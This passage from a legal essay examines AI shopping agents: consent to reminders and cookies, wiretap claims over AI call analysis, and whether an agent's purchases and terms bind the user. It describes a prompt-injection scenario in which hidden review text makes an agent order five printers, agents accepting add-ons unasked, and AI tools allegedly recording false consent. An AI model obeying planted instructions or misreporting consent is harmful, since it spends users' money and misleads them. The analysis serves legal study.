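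Under current law the shop may not have owed anyone this message. ROSCA requires no reminder. California requires one before a free trial ends only if the trial lasts more than 31 days, so the rule doesn't cover the ink plan's 30-day trial. Since July 2025 California has also required an annual reminder, but the user complains after five charges, before that reminder is due. A business may send the annual reminder through the medium that activated the subscription, or through one the consumer is accustomed to using with the business. A shop could argue that the agent is that medium. The wording supports this argument, although the legislature was clearly thinking of email, post and telephone.

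In the EU, customers who weren't clearly and explicitly told at the start that a free trial would become a paid plan can withdraw again when the paid period begins. The Court of Justice decided this in its 2023 Sofatutor case, which concerned an online learning service that was free for 30 days and then cost money. Customers who had been properly told could withdraw only once, at the beginning. So if telling the agent counts as telling the user, the ink plan's customer could withdraw only at the start, and that period has passed. If it doesn't, a new 14-day period started with the paid plan. The directive extends that period by up to 12 months when the trader hasn't told the consumer about the right to withdraw, so the user might still be able to withdraw even after the fifth charge.

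Article 20 of the proposed Act would make the notice compulsory. According to *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription* (Nordqvist, 2026), the customer would have to receive a reminder and actively accept the change before the first payment. If the customer didn't respond, the plan would end. That would have protected this user, whose agent did nothing, but it wouldn't protect a user whose agent clicks "accept" because its task is to keep the printer working.

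A court interpreting Article 20 could accept the agent's click if the user had given it a relevant instruction, such as "keep any subscription under $15 a month", because the user would at least have decided something about subscriptions. An order to buy a printer for at most $200 includes no decision about subscriptions, and accepting the plan on that basis would bring back the forgotten subscriptions that the article is meant to prevent. Sibony and colleagues note that another article bans conduct, including interface design, that undermines these rules. A shop that sent its reminders only to software it knew would accept them might well break that ban.

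The shop can avoid most of this by also writing to the user's ordinary email address. The email costs almost nothing, gives the shop a dated record, and, as BAWAG suggests, is the kind of active notice the Court of Justice expects. However, the shop would lose the customers who cancel after reading it.

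## Privacy consent given by an agent and messages read by one

A shop can sometimes meet a duty to inform by telling the agent, but a cookie banner also requires an answer. The printer agent encounters the banner as soon as it opens the shop's page. Its user has said nothing about cookies, the small files that sites store on a visitor's device, often to track what the visitor does.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires a site to get consent before it stores information on a visitor's device or reads what is already there. It exempts whatever is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has requested, so an online shop can remember the contents of a basket without asking. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", where the data subject is the person the data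 describes. That person must consent through a statement or a clear affirmative action, and the site must be able to prove that they did.

### When the agent clicks "accept all"

Consent is not freely given if the person has no genuine choice or suffers for refusing. A shop that puts "reject" next to "accept" gives the user a choice, even if the user's agent, like those Nitu and colleagues tested, usually accepts an ordinary banner that blocks the page. That tendency comes from the software, not from pressure by the shop, though a shop that designed its banner around it would have a weaker case. Rida points to another kind of pressure. If people can in practice reach a service only through an assistant, their dependence on it may undermine their consent.

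Consent must also be specific, so a person must be able to agree to one purpose and refuse another. A user who tells an agent to accept cookies everywhere has agreed to tracking by companies they have never heard of, for purposes nobody has yet stated. An instruction such as "Allow visitor counting, refuse advertising" is more specific, but it still doesn't identify the company that would receive the consent.

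The hardest requirement to meet is that consent be informed. The GDPR's preamble says a person should know at least who will use the data and why. In Planet49 (2019), the Court of Justice added that a site must state how long its cookies last and whether other companies can read them. When an agent consents for a user, only the agent has received this information. A court could treat the user as knowing what the agent knows. Unlike in a dispute over a false advertisement, this would help the company that wants the data and harm the person the rule protects.

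Finally, consent must be unambiguous. In Planet49, the court also held that a pre-ticked box is not consent, because the visitor may not have noticed it. An agent's click is at least an action, but it may show only that the agent had to click to get past the banner. Under the GDPR's preamble, people can consent by choosing technical settings, so a user could perhaps consent once, in the agent's settings, instead of on every site.

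An agent that clicks "accept all" without instructions probably gives no valid consent. Clicking "reject all" is much safer, because a site that needs consent is not allowed to track anyone without it, so refusing changes nothing. The GDPR also lets people use automated means to object to some uses of their data. In 2023 a Berlin court held, in a case against LinkedIn, that a browser's "Do Not Track" signal could be such an objection.

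The shop may not know that an agent clicked, but it must still prove the consent, and the agent's log might show that the user never chose anything. However, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that regulators can fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach, so a shop that couldn't recognise the agent might only have to stop using the data. That gives shops a reason not to check. Protocols that record the user's instruction alongside the click would make it harder for a shop to claim that it didn't know.

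### Stated preferences and guesses

If a user's settings say to refuse advertising cookies, an agent that refuses them is passing on the user's decision. Another user may have said only that they like to save money, while the shop offers 5 percent off, or $9 on the $180 printer, to visitors who accept tracking. If the agent accepts, it is predicting what the user would want. The prediction may be right, but the GDPR requires an indication of the person's wishes, and the agent's prediction is not one.

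Many cases fall in between, because users will give broad instructions and agents will fill in the rest. A judge could look for the instruction that led to the click and check whether it would also have supported the opposite answer. "Refuse advertising cookies" supports only refusing the shop's offer, while "Save me money" might support either answer, since a user could care about prices and still not want to sell their browsing history for $9.

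A user's stated preference can also fail to give the shop valid consent, even if the agent follows it exactly. "Accept whatever gets the job done fastest" is clear, but it is neither specific nor informed.

### How software can refuse in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) mostly uses the opposite default. A business it covers may generally sell an adult's personal information until that person opts out, so software that can only refuse on a person's behalf is already useful.

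People can opt out with a browser signal. The best known is Global Privacy Control, a setting that makes the browser send a request with every page it fetches. California's regulations require businesses that sell personal information, or share it for targeted advertising, to treat a qualifying signal as a valid opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, ignored such signals. Since January 2026 businesses have also had to show visitors whether they have honoured the signal, and from January 1, 2027, another law will require browsers to offer the setting.

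The regulations describe a signal that a "platform, technology, or mechanism" sends on the consumer's behalf, which seems broad enough to cover an AI agent. But the CCPA calls for signals that don't presuppose what the consumer wants, so a signal that an agent sends on its own initiative is less likely to qualify than one the user switched on. If the signal conflicts with a setting on the business's own site, the business must follow the signal, though it may ask the consumer about the conflict. So a user's standing refusal would override an agent's careless click on "accept all".

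The other route is an authorised agent, which the regulations define as a person or business the consumer has authorised to act for them. Software can't be an authorised agent, but the company that provides it could. A business may refuse an authorised agent's opt-out request if it comes without the consumer's signed permission. The agent may not use the consumer's information for its own unrelated purposes.

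Consent to tracking is harder to delegate. The CCPA defines consent in nearly the same words as the GDPR, but also lists who may give it for a consumer: a legal guardian, a conservator or someone with a power of attorney. An AI agent's provider that wanted to accept tracking for its users would probably need a power of attorney, which few people would sign for an ordinary purchase.

### The European proposal for automatic answers

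The European Commission proposed something similar on November 19, 2025, in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. Article 88a would have moved the rules on cookies that involve personal data into the GDPR. Sites would have had to let users refuse with one click, and then wait at least six months before asking again. Article 88b would have required sites to accept answers that software sends automatically, and all but the smaller browser companies to provide a way to send them. Automated consent would have had to meet the GDPR's usual conditions, but an automated refusal would not. Media services were exempt, so the magazine with the printer review could have kept its banner while the shop had to obey the signal.

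*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, that deletes both articles. The position keeps the ePrivacy Directive's consent rule and lists six purposes that need no consent, including measuring advertisements matched only to the page. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany and France had opposed the Commission's plan because they feared it would harm the European economy. Germany still voted against the final text, as did Austria and Estonia. Germany thought a three-month wait would be enough.

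Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, reports that 19 groups asked in September 2026 for Article 88b's return, with signals that bind each company for each purpose. That design would help with the requirement that consent be specific. Google had argued that automatic signals could harm online advertising, according to CADE's *noyb says EU Council move could keep cookie banners*. The privacy group noyb replied that people could still have consented to particular sites and purposes. For now the ePrivacy Directive applies unchanged, and no EU legislation requires the shop to accept a browser signal as the answer to its cookie banner.

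### The case for agents that refuse

In *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, Pasquale and Carter (2025) want AI agents to do more of this work. They start from an argument by the law professors Kar and Yu that most online privacy terms are "pseudo-contract", which courts should not enforce. If courts agreed, companies would have to make their requests for data short and plain. Pasquale and Carter doubt that people would read even those requests. They cite a study in which only about 0.2 percent of software shoppers opened the licence agreement for at least a second.

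Under one proposal, a user could describe their views on privacy in a short interview, and an agent could then judge which requests the user would accept. The agent would mainly turn down objectionable terms rather than negotiate. The proposal includes laws that would make companies give agents access to customers' accounts and stop companies from cutting off existing customers who decline new terms.

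Pasquale and Carter also worry about who would supply the agents. Companies that depend on data could build lenient agents and promote them through app stores, where stricter rivals would be hard to find. Such an agent could play down the risks of a request, or collect data itself while claiming to need it to explain the terms. The result would be "a privatization of data protection policy", because companies' default settings would determine the choices attributed to the public. They propose licensing agents, imposing a legal duty of loyalty on them, or having the government build or subsidise some.

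Honest agents could still make bad bargains. A bank might offer a small discount to anyone who lets its app track their other apps. Each customer may be content with the deal, but the bank gets a database worth far more than the discounts. Pasquale and Carter suggest, as a starting point, that companies pay people at least 66 percent of the data's expected value. They acknowledge that this value is open to dispute and expect companies to hire experts to minimise it.

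For simple refusals, a browser signal works as well as an agent and doesn't need to interpret anything. An AI agent is most useful when the answer depends on the site, the purpose or the price, but that is also when it is most likely to guess. In the EU, interviewing its user would give an agent a good basis for refusing consent but a poor one for giving it. To guess accurately, an agent needs a lot of information about its user, so its provider might learn more than the cookies would have revealed.

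Another objection is political. If companies must keep serving people who refuse tracking, and most agents refuse by default, the effect is close to a ban. A legislature could debate and pass that ban openly, instead of leaving it to whoever writes the default. Pasquale and Carter partly accept this. They think strong regulation may well be the better solution, and offer agents as second best because they consider such regulation extremely unlikely at the federal level in the United States. That defence is reasonable there but weaker in Europe, where legislators are still deciding whether to require a simple signal.

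### When software reads a person's messages

California's main privacy rule for software that reads what people write and say is Section 631(a) of the Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. It covers anyone who, without the consent of all parties, "reads, or attempts to read, or to learn the contents or meaning" of a message in transit. Victims can recover $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater. A party to a conversation isn't liable for wiretapping it, so lawsuits focus on outside companies whose software handles calls and chats for a business.

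Judges disagree about when such a company is an outsider. Under the "extension" test, it is the business's tool, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the "capability" test, being able to use the conversation that way is enough to make it an outsider. Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test in August 2025 in Taylor v. ConverseNow, a case about an AI assistant that takes telephone orders for pizza (Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). In Ambriz v. Google, another judge refused to dismiss a claim that Google's AI service for call centres had wilfully tried to learn what callers were saying (Gibbons Law Alert's *CIPA Litigation and the "Technological Capability" to Violate California's Privacy Laws*).

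*Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes two later rulings. In November 2025, a court in southern California let a claim proceed against Invoca, whose software turns customers' calls into transcripts, reports and dashboards. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois ruled on a patient's suit against RingCentral, which transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. The court allowed her to sue because the secret listening she alleged resembled a traditional invasion of privacy, even though software did the listening. But her claim under the federal Wiretap Act failed because the Act exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business, and the court found AI analysis essential to what RingCentral sells. The exemption therefore seems to favour companies that sell call analysis as their product.

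None of these rulings directly decides whether it matters that no person read or heard the messages, though they suggest that this is not an automatic defence. The California rulings are also preliminary, because a judge who refuses to dismiss a claim has only assumed that the allegations are true.

Companies have done better once judges examined the evidence. In Doe v. Eating Recovery Center, decided in October 2025, a treatment provider's website had sent Meta data about a visitor. Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that the data could count as the contents of a communication but found that Meta had not read the data in transit (Duane Morris' *California federal court narrows CIPA in transit liability* (2025)). He applied the rule of lenity because the Act is a criminal statute, and he urged the legislature to "step up" and clarify how the Act applies to websites (Inside Class Actions' *California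 court grants summary judgment for defendant* (2025)). In another case, a retailer won because the customer had no evidence that its chat supplier read messages before they arrived (Inside Class Actions' *California court dismisses wiretapping claims regarding retailers website chat feature* (2026)).

The timing of the software's analysis explains much of this pattern. An AI assistant on a telephone call has to process the caller's words during the call, as the caller speaks. A web message arrives in a fraction of a second, and the software usually analyses it afterwards. The law therefore protects a spoken pizza order better than a typed question about an illness. This makes little sense as privacy policy, but it follows from the words "in transit".

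The better view is that a company learns through its software, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Comet's Assistant as its user's tool. Otherwise a company could analyse every call in California as long as no employee listened. Copyright law can excuse copying when no human reads the copy, because the harm there comes from people enjoying a work without paying. But software can harm a caller by labelling the call "angry" or "ill" and storing the label, whether or not anyone heard the call. A company could argue that only people read or learn, and that a rule covering software would endanger spam filters and automatic translation. A spam filter that deletes a message and reports nothing does much less harm, though, so a court could reasonably look at what the company is able to learn from the software's output.

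### The printer shop's cookies and chat window

Suppose the user lives in the EU and the agent clicks "accept all" on the shop's banner. The user gave no instruction about cookies, so the shop probably has no valid consent for its advertising cookies. It can still keep the basket cookie, and it can still sell the printer because contract law governs the sale separately.

The harm depends on where the agent's browser runs. If it runs on the user's own computer, as Comet does, the cookies stay there and can track the user for months. If it runs in the provider's data centre, the shop has stored nothing on the user's device, so the ePrivacy Directive may not protect the user. The GDPR still applies if the shop links the visit to the user's account or delivery address.

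Suppose a California user's agent opens the shop's chat window, gives the user's name and asks whether the printer works without the ink plan. Another company's AI answers for the shop, and that company keeps the conversation to improve its model. The company is probably an outsider under the capability test, but the user would still need evidence that it read the message in transit, and the retailer's victory shows how hard that is to find. A court would also have to accept that the agent's words were the user's communication, which seems right where the agent passes on personal details for the user's own purchase.

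*Eavesdropping by algorithm* explains that in Javier v. Assurance IQ (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that agreeing to a privacy policy after entering information doesn't authorise a recording that has already happened. The shop would therefore have to show its notice before the chat begins. It would also have to persuade a court that the agent's click was the user's consent. The $5,000 at stake for one chat is more than 80 times the $60 the user paid for ink.

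Software can also create false evidence of consent. Farley and Saladrigas report that patients suing Californian healthcare providers allege that AI tools recorded their appointments without permission and then wrote in the notes that the patients had agreed. A judge should look for the user's own instruction before relying on an entry such as "user accepted data sharing" in the printer agent's log.

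The user's agent might also search the user's email for the model number of the old printer. The user has agreed to this, but the people who wrote those emails have not, and Section 631 requires consent from all parties. Section 631 probably doesn't cover a search of old messages, because they are no longer in transit. It is more likely to cover an agent that analyses each message as it arrives. In Thele v. Google, which was pending in May 2026, the plaintiff alleges that Google turned on Gemini features by default to analyse people's emails, chats and meetings without their informed consent.

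## Whether an agent's purchase binds the user

Privacy law depends on what a person wants, and an agent's click is weak evidence of that. An agent can satisfy contract law more easily, because courts decide whether two people made a deal mainly from how each one's words and conduct would have looked to the other. In Lucy v. Zehmer, a Virginia case from 1954, a couple signed an agreement to sell their farm for $50,000, written on the back of a restaurant bill. The husband later said it had been a joke. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had good reason to take them seriously. For the same reason, people usually can't escape a contract they signed without reading.

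The printer shop is in much the same position as that buyer, because it received an order from the user's account, with the user's address and card, and couldn't see the instruction behind it. But the Zehmers signed the paper themselves. The user only told software to buy a printer, so to enforce the order, a court has to treat the software's click as the user's conduct.

### The American statutes

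American legislators dealt with much of this problem long before AI agents existed. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute for the states to adopt, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025).

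UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without human review. The official comments give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer. Nobody decides on each order, so the comments find the necessary intention in "the programing and use of the machine". They also call an electronic agent its user's tool and treat its actions as the user's.

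The carmaker's computer orders what someone programmed it to order, while the printer agent picks the printer itself. The drafters anticipated software that might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and their comments suggest that courts could then adjust their reading of the definition, but don't explain how. Proskauer adds that the person who programs an AI agent is no longer the person who uses it. If a provider has programmed its agent to favour a partner shop, the provider and the user have different intentions, and the comments don't settle whose intention counts.

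The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more cautious. It prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define what makes an action attributable. TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word* reports that a Senate committee considering an earlier version of the bill left that question to existing common law. This matters most in New York, whose own electronic signature law doesn't expressly provide for electronic agents.

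These statutes remove an objection to the contract, but a court still has to find an agreement under ordinary contract law. UETA applies only if both sides agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from the circumstances. *Delegating to Machines*, a March 2026 presentation for practitioners, asks whether the merchant must have agreed to deal with AI agents in particular. A shop with an online checkout has clearly agreed to electronic orders, so this question will probably matter only when a shop that bans agents wants to cancel a sale.

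### When the software makes the mistake

UETA lets people undo some mistaken transactions. Suppose someone orders 1,000 cartridges instead of 100 from an automated shop that offers no chance to correct the order. The buyer can cancel by promptly reporting the mistake and returning the goods, as long as they haven't benefited from them.

The comments limit this right to human error. If the buyer's own software makes the mistake, the general law of mistake applies. A person who ticks the wrong box therefore has a clearer right to cancel than a person whose agent ticks it. *Delegating to Machines* describes the right more broadly, as covering contracts that an individual made in error "using the agent", which is hard to reconcile with the comments.

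General contract law protects the user less. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a party can escape a contract over its own mistake about a basic assumption if the effect is serious and the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A party can also escape if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Neither rule helps a party who bears the risk of the mistake, for instance because they knew they had limited information and went ahead anyway. A shop could argue that anyone who sends software to buy a printer unseen has done this. The user could reply that they accepted the risk of a mediocre printer, but not the risk of a subscription they never asked for.

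UETA protects users less than an early proposal would have. TinyFish reports that in 1999 a working group sent the drafters a preliminary memorandum proposing that an electronic agent's operations count as its user's acts, with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The Act contains no such list. Under the comments, a hacker's intervention could defeat attribution, and malfunctions are left to the law of mistake. There is no separate defence in the comments for software that works as designed but does something its user couldn't have predicted, which is the defence an AI agent's user is most likely to need.

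Hijacking has also become harder to define. If a thief steals the user's password and orders five printers, the order isn't the user's act. But suppose someone posts a review on the shop's site with hidden text telling visiting agents to order five printers. The user's own agent then places the order from the user's account, and an innocent shop ships the goods. A court could reasonably ask who could have prevented this. The shop controls what appears on its pages and the agent's provider can make it harder to trick, while the user can do very little.

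### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting on July 11, 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. It has no legal force until a state enacts it. The official guide published with the text (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists no enactments, so a judge has to check whether national law includes the model law. It is meant to supplement UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, which more than 90 states had enacted.

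Article 1 of the Model Law defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without needing human review or intervention. The definition includes systems that may produce different outputs from the same input, as AI models often do. An agent still meets the definition if the user watches it work. Under Article 2, the law applies to both forming and performing contracts, but gives way to other legislation, including consumer protection law. A country that enacts the Model Law can therefore keep strict rules about order buttons. Under Article 3, judges should interpret the text with its international origin in mind. Under Article 4, nobody has to use an automated system.

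Article 5 prevents a court from holding a contract invalid "on the sole ground" that no person reviewed the software's actions. The contract can still fail for any other reason, such as fraud. Article 6 gives similar protection to contracts written in computer code and to terms that depend on changing data, such as a market price.

Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its operation, who benefited and what the usual trade practices are. In the printer purchase, the provider controls much of the agent's operation, but the user asked for the printer and receives it. The guide also distinguishes using a system from operating it as a service, so the purchase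 is most naturally attributed to the user.

An unexpected outcome isn't enough to defeat attribution under Article 7 of the Model Law. But attribution only identifies the person behind an action, and other rules determine what that person owes. The Model Law also leaves any claim by the user against the provider to other law.

Article 8 deals with unexpected actions, and it is optional for enacting states. It prevents one party from relying on an action by the other party's automated system if two conditions are met:

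- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

According to the guide, a business that uses an automated system ordinarily bears the risk of what the system does, but Article 8 limits that principle. It covers programming errors, interference by third parties, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. A court can use the article to remove a single term and leave the rest of the contract in place, so the user could keep the printer without the ink plan.

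Article 8 has two weaknesses. It doesn't specify who must prove that its conditions are met, although the shop will hold most of the evidence about what the shop knew. It also lets the parties agree otherwise, so an agent could unexpectedly accept terms that waive the user's protection against unexpected acceptances. Legislators who adopt the article for consumer sales should probably make it mandatory.

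Of the last two articles, Article 9 preserves duties to disclose information about automated systems, and Article 10 prevents a party from excusing a breach of the law merely because it used such a system. For example, a shop couldn't excuse hiding a monthly charge by blaming its checkout software.

The drafters also considered a rule for determining what a person intends or knows when software acts for them. One suggestion was to infer this from how the system was designed and the circumstances in which it was deployed. The drafters left the matter to judges because national rules and the facts of each case vary so much.

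### A legal agent or a tool

In agency law, which predates software agents, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. The agent has actual authority to do what the principal's instructions reasonably allow. The agent has apparent authority if the principal's words or actions lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act, even if the principal privately forbade it.

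Suppose a company tells its office assistant to spend at most $200 on a printer, and the assistant charges a $250 printer to the company's account at a local store. The assistant had no actual authority to buy it. But if the company had always let its assistant use the account, and the store knew of no limit, the company will probably have to pay. It can then try to recover the loss from the assistant for disobeying.

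These rules fit software poorly because it isn't a person, owes no duties and has no money to repay anyone. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and UETA's comments take the same view. The Ninth Circuit similarly called Comet's Assistant a tool, but it was interpreting statutes about computer access.

Whether a court treats an AI agent as a tool or as a legal agent matters little when the software follows its instructions, but more when it goes beyond them. In an example from Proskauer, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the AI buys a pair from Britain for £250. If the AI is a tool, the user has ordered £250 shoes and has to rely on the law of mistake to get out of the purchase. If the court applies agency rules, the user has to pay only if the shop reasonably believed, because of something the user did, that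 the purchase was authorised.

*Delegating to Machines* suggests that an order from the user's authenticated account could justify a shop's belief that the user approved the purchase. If courts accept a login as enough, apparent authority will hold users to almost everything their agents buy, as the tool approach does. A court could demand more from a shop that receives the user's spending limit with the order, because a shop that has been sent a $100 limit can't reasonably believe that the user approved a $250 purchase.

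Courts can use the idea of authority without treating the software as a person. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that rules of agency and attribution can achieve the practical results that others seek by giving AI legal personality. They treat an AI system's legal status and the attribution of its conduct as separate questions.

An agent's authority may not be enough to bind the user, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. The more choices an agent makes, the harder it is to treat its final click as the user's agreement to that deal. In one of the firm's examples, which is similar to the ink plan, a household's agent buys a suitable replacement product, but the terms turn the purchase into a subscription that nobody in the household reviewed. The agent had authority to choose a product, but the household can still dispute whether it agreed to the subscription.

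### Why the user might have to pay

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, give a general reason for holding people to what their AI does. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so under those rules the people using the AI could escape liability. Ayres and Balkin therefore favour objective standards, which judge outward conduct. They also argue that people shouldn't face a lower standard for using software instead of a human agent.

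Contract law already uses an objective standard, so the argument applies easily to purchases. As TinyFish summarises their position, someone who uses an AI to make contracts can't get out of them by pleading ignorance of what it did.

The shop can also argue that if users could cancel any purchase they hadn't personally approved, they would keep the bargains and cancel the rest. Someone whose agent booked a $400 flight could cancel it if the fare fell to $300 and keep it if the fare rose to $500. Airlines and shops would then refuse agents or charge more to everyone who used one. The user also chose the agent, wrote the instruction and could have asked to approve the order.

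That last point is less convincing for consumers than for companies. A company can test its purchasing software and set detailed limits, but an ordinary user sees a text box and can't know how the model treats pre-selected extras. Ayres and Balkin's reasoning could also support holding the provider, as well as the user, to an objective standard, since the provider releases the software and knows much more about its risks.

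### Shifting the loss to the provider or the shop

*From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stern and Greenwood, 2025) describes a hypothetical shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. The provider is best placed to prevent such mistakes because it can test the agent on thousands of checkouts. If 10,000 users each lose $60 to the same fault, they lose $600,000 in total, but hardly any of them will sue. Making the provider pay for these losses would give it a reason to find the fault before they occur.

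A provider could object that it would then be liable for every purchase that went wrong, even when the cause was the user's vague instruction. It might also ask for approval so often that the agent became useless. A narrower rule could make the provider pay only when its agent ignores a clear instruction or takes on a commitment the user never mentioned.

For now, contracts usually make the user responsible. Proskauer reports that the terms of early AI-agent devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to cover claims arising from their use. A court may refuse to enforce such terms if the provider hid them or if they are unconscionable. The user's position is stronger if the provider is legally the user's agent, because the provider then owes the user loyalty and obedience. Stern and Greenwood therefore advise providers to think carefully about whether they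 take on that role.

Legislation could impose a similar duty. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. In a summary of the June draft, Warner's office (2026) describes a framework that would let people appoint "custodial user agents" to act for them online, and in their best interests. Under such a duty, a provider would find it hard to defend steering users towards subscriptions for a commission, but an honest mistake would be less clearly a breach.

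The case for making the shop bear the loss is strongest when the shop's own design causes the mistake. UETA already applies this reasoning to human buyers, because a shop can protect itself from their errors by adding a confirmation screen. A shop could similarly require a separate answer to "Do you want the ink plan?", with no option pre-selected. But the shop can't see what the user told the agent, and it may not know that software placed the order if the agent presents itself as an ordinary browser, as Comet did on Amazon.

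### The nearest court decisions

American courts have long held companies to the output of their own computers. In State Farm v. Bockhorst, from 1972, an insurer's computer mistakenly reinstated a lapsed car policy, backdated to cover an accident. A federal appeals court enforced the policy, reasoning that a computer only follows the directions of the people who program it. That reasoning is less convincing for an AI agent because its programmers can't fully predict its choices.

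TinyFish calls a 2020 ruling by Singapore's Court of Appeal the closest thing to a real test of the problem. In Quoine v. B2C2, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading software to complete sales at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and the seller sued. The exchange argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that the seller had known they would. Because software had made the trades, the majority looked at what the seller's programmer had known from writing the program up to the time of the trades. The programmer hadn't expected to profit from a mistake, so the exchange lost. One judge dissented because he thought the error was so obvious that the trades should not stand.

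The court limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always do the same thing in the same conditions. For those programs, it makes sense to look at what the programmer knew. An AI agent's programmer, however, may not foresee a particular purchase. The ruling is still useful in a dispute with a shop, because the shop's checkout is usually an ordinary program, and the people who designed it may know exactly how buyers' agents respond to it.

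In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its website chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about fares for bereaved travellers. The customer won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether the software had formed a contract. Because the chatbot belonged to the seller, the case is more helpful to a customer misled by a shop's AI than to a shop seeking payment for something a customer's agent bought. None of these decisions settles whether a consumer must pay for an AI agent's unwanted purchase.

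### Who pays for the printer and the ink

The printer purchase clearly binds the user under every rule, because the user asked for a printer and the price was within the limit. Under UETA the agent's order is the user's act, and Article 7 of the Model Law leads to the same result. Under agency law, the agent had actual authority. The user can't cancel the contract for mistake just because they dislike the printer the agent chose within the instruction.

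Whether the user owes the $60 for the ink plan depends first on what the instruction covered. Authority to buy a printer includes the ordinary steps needed to buy it, such as choosing a delivery date. Authority for monthly payments with no end date is much harder to find, particularly if the shop let buyers decline the plan. If the $200 limit covered everything the purchase would cost, only the first payment stayed within it. But the agent accepted one open-ended plan, so it makes more sense for a court to decide whether the user agreed to the plan at all than to charge the user for the first payment and refund the other $48.

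Suppose the charge was properly displayed and the shop had no reason to suspect a problem. Under the tool approach, the plan is part of the user's order, and the law of mistake is unlikely to help the user because the shop neither knew of the mistake nor caused it. Agency law probably gives the same result through apparent authority, since a shop would expect anyone trusted to buy a printer to be able to order ink. Article 8 doesn't help either, because its second condition requires the shop to have had reason to know of the problem. The user would owe the shop the $60 and could try to recover it from the provider, but the provider's terms probably exclude the claim.

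The result changes if the shop knew that agents often accept add-ons unintentionally. It would then have had reason to know of the mistake under American law, and could not easily claim that it reasonably believed the plan was authorised. Article 8's second condition may also be met. Under all these rules, the shop would probably have to return the $60, less the value of any ink already used. The user could still keep the printer if the court treats the plan as a separate agreement or removes it under Article 8.

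How often the mistake happens matters a great deal. Suppose that, on seeing the first charge, buyers cancel 700 of every 1,000 ink plans that agents accept, but only 100 of every 1,000 that people choose themselves. The shop then knows that an agent's acceptance is probably unwanted. If buyers cancelled 150 of the agents' plans instead, the shop would know that some acceptances were mistakes but have little reason to suspect any particular one. It might still have to act if a simple question at checkout would prevent most of the mistakes.

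The shop can use the same evidence against the user. If everyone knows that agents accept add-ons, the user could reasonably have expected it too, and Article 8's first condition is not met. A judge should therefore ask what each side could have known. The shop has seen thousands of orders and cancellations, while the user may have bought one printer. The guide supports this approach. It says that expectations depend on all the circumstances and that a party may not readily understand information about how an automated system works. A company that has used the same agent for hundreds of orders would have a much weaker claim to surprise.

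The user's conduct after the purchase also counts. In agency law, a principal who learns of an unauthorised deal and keeps its benefits ratifies it, which makes it binding. If the user saw the first $12 charge, understood it and kept printing with the shop's ink, the user should pay. If the user first noticed after the fifth charge and cancelled that day, the shop can argue only that the user should have checked the bank statement sooner. That is a reason to limit the refund, but it is poor evidence that the user agreed to the plan.

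## Which contract terms bind the user when only the agent saw them

A user whose AI agent bought a printer can clearly owe the shop for it and still dispute the terms of the sale. The agent accepted the shop's terms at checkout, and no person read them. They include an arbitration clause, which would keep a dispute over a $60 ink charge out of court.

Buyers commonly agree to terms they haven't read. According to Boyack's *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms*, most courts presume that a company's standard terms make up the contract. Under the "duty to read", which Barnes defends in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, buyers who outwardly agree are bound by all the terms. Courts justify this partly on the ground that the buyer had a fair chance to read them, but a user whose agent agreed to the terms was never on the page.

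### Clickwrap and browsewrap

American courts sort online terms by how the site obtains agreement. With clickwrap, the buyer ticks a box or clicks a button such as "I agree". With browsewrap, the terms sit behind a link, often at the bottom of the page, and the site treats anyone who keeps using it as having agreed. Many checkouts fall in between, with a sentence near the "Place order" button saying that clicking it means accepting the linked terms. Courts usually enforce clickwrap but seldom browsewrap.

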